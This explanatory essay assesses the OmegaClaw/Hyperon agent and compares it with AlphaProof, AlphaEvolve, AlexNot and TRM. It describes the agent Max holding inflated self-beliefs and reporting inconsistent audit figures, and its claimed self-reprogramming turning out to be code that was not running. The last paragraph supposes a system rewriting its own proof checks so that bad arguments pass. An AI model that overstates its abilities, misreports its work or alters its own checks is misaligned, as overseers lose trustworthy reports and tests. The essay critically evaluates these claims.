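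Goertzel thinks OmegaClaw's main advantage is memory. He told Shapira that the Atomspace lets it remember what it did and why, whereas the similar agent OpenClaw relies on searching for passages with similar vectors. But the Fetch.ai guide shows that OmegaClaw uses vectors too. By default, OmegaClaw also returns up to 20 items from a memory search and copies the last 30,000 characters of its history into the LLM's prompt. An ordinary harness can do all of this without an Atomspace, and these features may account for much of the difference users notice.

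### An agent that criticised a theorem

Goertzel's most detailed evidence is a conversation with Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent, about a mathematical paper on honesty. Goertzel had produced the paper within an hour or two with help from GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude and Gemini. The paper assumed that an agent could detect its own dishonest beliefs. Max objected that an agent whose knowledge is in separate compartments may never notice that one contradicts another. As evidence, Max cited an earlier audit in which it had missed several inflated beliefs about itself until a colleague named Kevin challenged them.

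Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about compulsory audits. It sets an upper limit on the agent's remaining dishonesty, a fraction whose denominator is λθ − B. Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden faults that the audits expose, and B is a constant for the burden of honest repairs. If θ is zero, raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent cannot avoid faults that nothing exposes.

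Max's objection was a good one, but Max supported it with inconsistent numbers. It said in one message that outside challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and in another that Kevin had caught two out of seven, from which it estimated θ at 0.286. With five inflated beliefs, θ should be 0.4 if Kevin caught two of them and 1 if he caught all five. Goertzel presents 0.286 as an observation that supports the theory and doesn't mention the inconsistency.

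His subtitle also says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When he asked Max about this a few days later, Max replied that it had written the audit code but that the code wasn't running in its main loop.

Goertzel says Max is far from human-level AGI. He describes it as ordinary LLMs with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning, and says it still lacks good control of inference and a way to create new concepts. An LLM with the same paper and a written record of the audit might well have raised the same objection. Nobody ran the conversation without the Hyperon layer, so we can't tell.

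His cybersecurity examples have the same limitation. In *DeAI After Mythos*, he describes how OmegaClaw could investigate a suspicious login by keeping two explanations separate, a dishonest employee and a stolen account, and looking for the evidence that would best distinguish them. The procedure is sensible, but to show that it works, researchers would need to test it on past incidents with known causes and compare it with an LLM-only agent. Neither post gives a score on ARC-AGI or any other shared benchmark.

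### With and without the symbolic tools

*Architectural Comparison*, a draft that the agent itself appears to have written, proposes making the missing comparison with four versions of the system that all use the same LLM.

| Version | Continuous loop and memory | Symbolic reasoning tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

If A did much better than B on the same tasks, the improvement would be due to the symbolic tools. The draft has no results for B, C or D, but it reports observations of one full system from April 2026. The agent used MeTTa commands in 23% of the cycles where it faced logical uncertainty. It also repeatedly made the same mistake about a person's identity. At first it never corrected the mistake unprompted, but after cycle 850 it did so within the same cycle 67% of the time.

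The draft attributes this improvement to the loop rather than the symbolic tools, the opposite of what Hyperon's supporters would hope for. The result is weak evidence either way. The 67% is reported without the number of cases it covers, and the agent was, in the draft's words, "both subject and observer". An agent that had really learned from the mistake would also have stopped making it.

Even the full experiment would not test the Atomspace properly, because version B loses the reasoning tools but keeps its memory. A proper test would need a fifth version that stores the same information as plain text. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the web for evaluations of OmegaClaw or Hyperon found no other comparison of this kind.

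### The tests Goertzel wants to build

Goertzel accepts that such comparisons are necessary. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written the week after the 2026 AGI conference, he admits that his team doesn't yet have a set of tests for general intelligence. He proposes to start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, add one mechanism at a time, and keep each one only if the new version does better than the old one under the same conditions.

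The proposed tests include a maze, a simulated garden for robots, mathematical proofs and a virtual laboratory. Specialised programs would provide a baseline for each, and some problems would stay hidden until the developers had frozen the code. Researchers could give an agent that fails in the maze a perfect map; if it still gets lost, the fault is in its planning.

The plan also includes a way to measure synergy between two mechanisms. Researchers would test the system with neither mechanism, with each alone, and with both. If the gain from both is larger than the sum of the separate gains, the excess comes from the combination. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as mechanisms are added, since 20 mechanisms would require over a million versions of the system. But if performance jumps only when all 20 are present, as Goertzel thinks it might, researchers could detect the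 jump with just 21 versions, the full system and 20 that each lack one mechanism.

This plan is much better than collecting striking conversations. Goertzel says that "one impressive demonstration" would not be enough, and his own account of Max doesn't meet that standard. He also acknowledges that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

Goertzel distrusts public benchmarks because developers learn to game them, so he wants OmegaClaw agents to build much of the new test suite. His hidden problems and specialist baselines would reduce the risk of favouritism. The plan's weakness is that outsiders would still have more reason to trust a test designed by someone else, so the project could use both its own tests and independent ones.

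### Forecasts and outcomes

| Date | Goertzel's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Human-level AGI within ten years "if we really, really try" | No AGI by 2017 |
| 2023 | A Hyperon alpha around the end of March 2024 | Released in November 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI contributions to long-standing unsolved problems during the year | Correct, through LLMs with proof checkers |
| January 2026 | Human-level AGI most likely in 2027 or 2028 | Too early to judge |
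| 2026, to Shapira | Human-level AGI around 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | Too early to judge |

When Shapira suggested that the first forecast had been a decade too early, Goertzel replied that it had depended on the world really trying, which he said did not happen until ChatGPT led governments and large companies to take AGI seriously. Shapira accepted this, and investment was indeed tiny by today's standards. But a forecast with this condition is hard to prove wrong, because any delay can be blamed on a lack of effort.

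If human-level AGI arrived in 2029, as Goertzel predicts, that wouldn't show that OpenCog's approach was right. Goertzel takes the date from Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and assumed that suitable software would follow. As Goertzel told Shapira, either larger LLMs or a combination of many methods would fit that forecast. If an LLM reached human-level AGI in 2029, it would confirm Goertzel's date but contradict his view of how to get there.

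### Whether lack of money explains the record

OpenCog says in its list that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills" and that it has far more ideas than time or money. Goertzel adds that Hyperon had no scalable infrastructure until recently. These are good reasons why nobody has built a large Hyperon system, but they explain the lack of small-scale results less well, because several useful tests need very little computing power.

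SCAN, the test in which neural networks failed to combine "jump" with other words, has only 20,910 short commands. If OpenCog's MOSES or PLN had learned the rules from the training examples and handled "jump" correctly, that would have demonstrated the advantage Goertzel claims for explicit knowledge. The result would count only if the system found the rules itself, because a programmer could easily write them by hand.

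ARC-AGI-1 offered another opportunity. The 2020 winner searched through hand-written operations, a method similar to that of MOSES. The competition also limited computation, which put a small team at less of a disadvantage than almost anywhere else in AI.

PLN would also be easy to test. Researchers could hide some of the facts in a public database, have PLN estimate their probabilities, and see whether about 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true. This test would show how often PLN makes mistakes like the one about the cacti in the greenhouse.

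The obvious way to test OmegaClaw is to run it on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games twice, once with the Atomspace and once with text notes instead. The two runs would cost about $17,000 at the roughly $340 per game that GPT-6 Astra cost, and less with a cheaper model. According to the Fetch.ai guide, users can switch between LLM providers, so the team could repeat the experiment with a weaker LLM. If the scores fell sharply with the weaker LLM but hardly changed without the Atomspace, most of OmegaClaw's ability would be coming from the LLM.

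The developers could fairly reply that programmers' time was scarcer than computing power, and that a small success might not carry over to a large system. They might also say that general intelligence appears only when many parts work together. But Goertzel argues in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that a good component should improve some measurable abilities even before the others are in place. If so, the project could have produced evidence without building a complete mind.

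The same post suggests another explanation for the thin record. Goertzel says a component that shows promise in a small test always needs a lot of adjustment before real use, including changes to how it represents knowledge and communicates with the other parts. Doing this for dozens of components at once, he says, becomes "an intractable global optimization problem". He is describing people who ask AI agents to combine 25 of his papers into one program, but OpenCog's developers have faced much the same problem for two decades. More money would let them try more combinations, but to learn which ones work they need the tests they have only now begun to design.

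## Other systems that add symbols or new algorithms to neural networks

Other teams have combined neural networks with formal logic or program search, or changed how networks learn, and have published measured results. OpenCog's limited record therefore doesn't show that its general idea is wrong.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, the language Alpöge later used for the Riemann proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a neural network suggests steps, and Lean carries out the valid ones and rejects the rest.

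Each step is a short command called a tactic. Suppose we want to prove that there is a prime larger than some number n. A useful tactic introduces p, the smallest factor of n! + 1 apart from 1. Two goals then remain, to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The second is true because if p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so would divide 1, which is impossible because p is not 1.

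AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the most promising tactics in Lean, passes the resulting goals back to the network, and continues until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Each tactic lowers the score by one point. When a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof counts only the longer branch. If one branch needs three more steps and the other five, the position's value is −5 rather than −8, which encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

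AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human proofs. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning. Few problems existed in Lean, so an LLM translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean versions. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on the attempts that Lean accepted. Even a bad translation could be useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

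For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while trying to solve them. An LLM writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network practises on these and the original. The table shows the share of problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. A TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

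| Method | Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Long search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| More training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Without the extra training, AlphaProof's IMO score falls from 58.3% to 43.7%. But the lower score came from a long search that used only a thousandth of the computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from more computing. The evidence for the main RL phase is clearer. After that phase, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Lean's contribution can't be tested the same way, because without Lean AlphaProof would have no reward to learn from.

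At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. The two it didn't solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two or three days of training for each problem, and experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

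AlphaProof is good evidence for combining a network's learned judgement with exact symbols, but it doesn't test whether a knowledge store like OpenCog's would help. AlphaProof stored what it learned in its network's parameters, while the library of mathematical concepts it used stayed fixed. Hubert and colleagues say research mathematics requires "theory building", which means continually adding new concepts to that library, and they leave this for future work. Goertzel wants a self-modifying store for much the same purpose.

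### AlphaEvolve and program search

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, improves programs by trial and selection, as MOSES does, but an LLM proposes the changes. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores each attempt (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). For example, if the aim is to find a large graph with a certain property, the evaluator checks that the graph has the property and returns its size.

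In each cycle, AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them into the LLM's prompt with their scores. The LLM suggests an edit, the evaluator runs the new program, and the database stores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the LLM as the source of mutations.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Programmers can multiply larger matrices by applying such a method repeatedly. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method would take 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, about 10% fewer. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program through 15 mutations, and that program found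 the method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

AlphaEvolve does better as its LLM improves, and it needs only thousands of samples from the LLM. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small LLMs, needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. Scaling and program search work together here, so the success of one is not evidence against the other.

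The value of the evolutionary part is less certain. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from an LLM and keeps the best. The other prompts the LLM with some of the programs that ran successfully to generate a new batch. With equal budgets, at least one of the simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting.

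*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) is more favourable to evolution. In its circle-packing tests, choosing good programs more often as parents worked better than random search or hill climbing. Hill climbing made quick gains and then stalled. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because generating a new batch of programs from successful ones is already a basic form of evolution. Feedback from earlier attempts seems useful, but elaborate ways of managing it may add little.

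*Simple Baselines* also finds that changing the space of programs to search improved results more than changing the search method, and people usually choose that space. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Much of the general intelligence in these projects may therefore have come from people, as Goertzel said of his program for finding background music.

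AlphaEvolve's database is somewhat like the Atomspace because it is an explicit store that the system fills with its own programs. But it contains attempts at a particular problem rather than general knowledge, and the programs are ordinary code.

### AlexNot and puzzles without a neural network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduces AlexNot, a system for solving ARC-AGI's grid puzzles. AlexNot is closer to the symbolic side of OpenCog because it uses no neural network. It searches for programs that turn each example's first grid into its second, and penalises errors and complexity. A rule such as "fill closed outlines with red" is much shorter than a list of every cell that changes, so it scores well if it fits the examples.

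AlexNot evolves candidate programs and guides the search with pattern-matchers based on concepts such as movement and counting. It keeps several possible programs with different weights, and people can read every step.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, assuming an hour on one processor costs less than half a cent. Even at ten times that price, each task would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

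Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three teams in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which ARC Prize (2025) lists as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the contest used private tasks. Case and Danger used public tasks, which developers can study while they design a system, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The work is self-published, but its code is public, so other researchers can test it.

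NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget at Nvidia, won the contest. The team moved much of the difficult reasoning to before the contest. According to Nvidia, larger models helped generate many artificial puzzles, and the team trained smaller networks on them. During the contest, those networks only had to adapt to each new puzzle by training on its few examples.

Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard on the website Kaggle. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than separately, which is plausible because the two methods probably fail on different puzzles. To measure AlexNot's contribution, the combined score should be compared with NVARC's score alone on the same leaderboard, because NVARC's 24.03% comes from a different set of tasks.

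AlexNot also benefits because its built-in concepts match the few basic ideas behind ARC-AGI's rules, while medicine and law have no such short list of basic ideas. A related version can recover differential equations from noisy data, which shows some flexibility, but Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Explicit programs don't always help either. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis reports a score of only 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2 after three months of work on generating Python solutions. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman had more success after he replaced Python programs with instructions in English. His system asks Grok-4, an LLM, for 30 sets of instructions, then revises the best ones, with at most 40 attempts per puzzle. English is less exact than code, but it can express a vague visual idea without defining every detail.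 Berman's system supports search over explicit hypotheses, but not the view that these must be written in a formal language such as MeTTa.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) instead changed the neural algorithm. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as Llama3-70B. It uses no explicit symbols and still learns by backpropagation.

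TRM works with a puzzle x, a current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serves as working notes. The network updates z six times and then uses it to revise y. It repeats this three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. The network has only two layers, but each round uses them 21 times, which amounts to 42 layers of calculation per round and 672 over 16 rounds. Training compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so TRM learns to improve an imperfect answer.

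TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that much larger models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse. Gemini scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of hard Sudokus, a version of TRM solved 87.4% after training on only 1,000 puzzles. When she sent the training signal back through only the final steps, accuracy fell to 56.5%. A network with four layers and fewer repetitions reached only 79.5%, perhaps because it overfitted the small training set.

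Repetition seems to matter less on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a released copy of TRM, which got 38.25% of the puzzles right after its first reasoning step and 40.50% at the end. Repetition may still have helped during training, but the finished model did little gradual reasoning on these puzzles.

Voting made a larger difference. TRM normally solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as ones with the colours changed or the grid rotated, and submits the most common answer. Its score fell from 40% to 29.25% when it made a single attempt at the original puzzle instead.

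Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM got every puzzle wrong when they replaced the label that identifies the puzzle. The way TRM is trained explains this better than memorisation does. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models of this kind train on a puzzle's examples beforehand and aren't given them when they solve it. The label is their only link to what they learned, so replacing it is like hiding the examples from a human solver, who would also fail.

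TRM is still seriously limited because it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle, whereas an LLM can read them in its prompt. TRM may be most useful as a component of a larger system. NVARC already includes an improved version of it, according to the description accompanying NVARC's code.

### Cheaper abilities and new abilities

The table compares these systems with a large general model. The scores come from different tests, so they do not form a ranking.

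| System | Result | Size or computing cost | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 58.3% of past IMO problems, without geometry | 500 TPU-days per problem | Problems stated in Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | Improved on the best known result in about 20% of over 50 problems | Thousands of LLM samples | Problems a program can score |
| AlexNot | 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks | $0.000035 per task | Grid puzzles; a related version finds equations |
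| NVARC | 24.03% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Within the contest's limits | Grid puzzles |
| TRM | 45% on ARC-AGI-1 | 7 million parameters | Puzzles like those it trains on |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning | About $340 per game | Language, mathematics, programming and computer use |

AlexNot and TRM show that a new algorithm can greatly reduce the resources some abilities require. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus gives another example, a planning system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with. He acknowledges that the planning system was purpose-built. AlexNot was also purpose-built, and its cost per task doesn't include the time people spent designing it for grid puzzles.

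It is much harder to show that new algorithms are needed to reach an ability at all. A small system's lead over the LLMs of its day is weak evidence of a permanent limit on LLMs. In 2025, TRM scored higher than much larger LLMs, but LLMs have since done well on the early ARC-AGI benchmarks, perhaps helped by practice on similar puzzles, and have improved quickly on very hard Sudokus.

AlphaProof's history is similar. Its designers used about 180,000 TPU-days to translate problems and run the main RL phase. Two years later, Claude, a general-purpose LLM, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The specialised network was a faster way to get good results in 2024, but mathematical ability did not depend on it. The later work still used a formal proof checker.

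The amount of computing power an algorithm needs can still determine what is possible, because Goertzel's claim is about the computing power people can realistically build. If an LLM needed a trillion times today's computing power to open a new scientific field and another algorithm needed only a thousand times, the other algorithm would be necessary in practice. To make this case, researchers would have to show that an efficiency advantage grows, or at least persists, as tasks become broader and less familiar. AlexNot and TRM have shown large advantages only on narrow tasks.

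### Whether tools make a system neurosymbolic

Researchers also disagree about what to call an LLM that runs programs or uses a proof checker. Gary Marcus calls it neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Marcus (2024) counted AlphaProof as an example in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. In May 2026 he said the same of Claude Code, citing its 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Later that month, he called the trend "absolute vindication" of his views.

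Others see an LLM with tools as a neural network that uses ordinary software. One post collected by Backlist equates "neurosymbolic techniques" with tools and says LLMs have used them since at least WebGPT in 2021. On this view, an LLM that uses a calculator is no more a hybrid than a person who uses one.

Marcus's use of "neurosymbolic" is reasonable under the usual broad definition. But that definition covers everything from AlphaProof, which learned through millions of exchanges with Lean, to a chatbot that occasionally uses a calculator, so it is more informative to describe what the symbolic part does. Lean supplies AlphaProof's training rewards, carries out each step and checks the finished proof, while a calculator only supplies an answer on request.

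Richard Sutton's objection to symbolic components applies more strongly to AlexNot's built-in concepts than to AlphaProof's use of Lean. Scientific American quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." People crafted Lean by hand, and it was essential to AlphaProof, but its rules only determine what counts as a proof, much as the rules of Go leave a player free to discover good moves. AlphaProof learned how to find proofs through search and RL, the methods Sutton recommends.

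Whether an LLM with tools counts as neurosymbolic affects how Claude Code's success bears on Goertzel's claim that AGI needs new algorithms. If it does count, the success shows that something besides a larger network is useful. But code interpreters and proof checkers are not new learning algorithms, and Goertzel predicted in 2023 that LLMs with tools would still fall short, so the same success can support Marcus and count against Goertzel. If the tools are only accessories, the success is due to the LLM, and the main support left for new algorithms is whatever RL added to pretraining. That reading can understate the tools' contribution, since mathematicians could hardly have trusted the Riemann proof without a checker.

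Neither label gives much support to the claim that AGI needs a shared store it can modify. Claude Code works with explicit programs and files, but it doesn't keep its facts, rules and procedures in one common format as Hyperon does. Lean also shows why there should be some symbols a system can't change. Its proof checks gave AlphaProof a reliable reward because AlphaProof could not change the rules of proof. If Hyperon could rewrite everything it used to check its own reasoning, it could make a bad argument pass by changing the test, so it would need some equivalent of Lean's kernel that its own programs could not edit.
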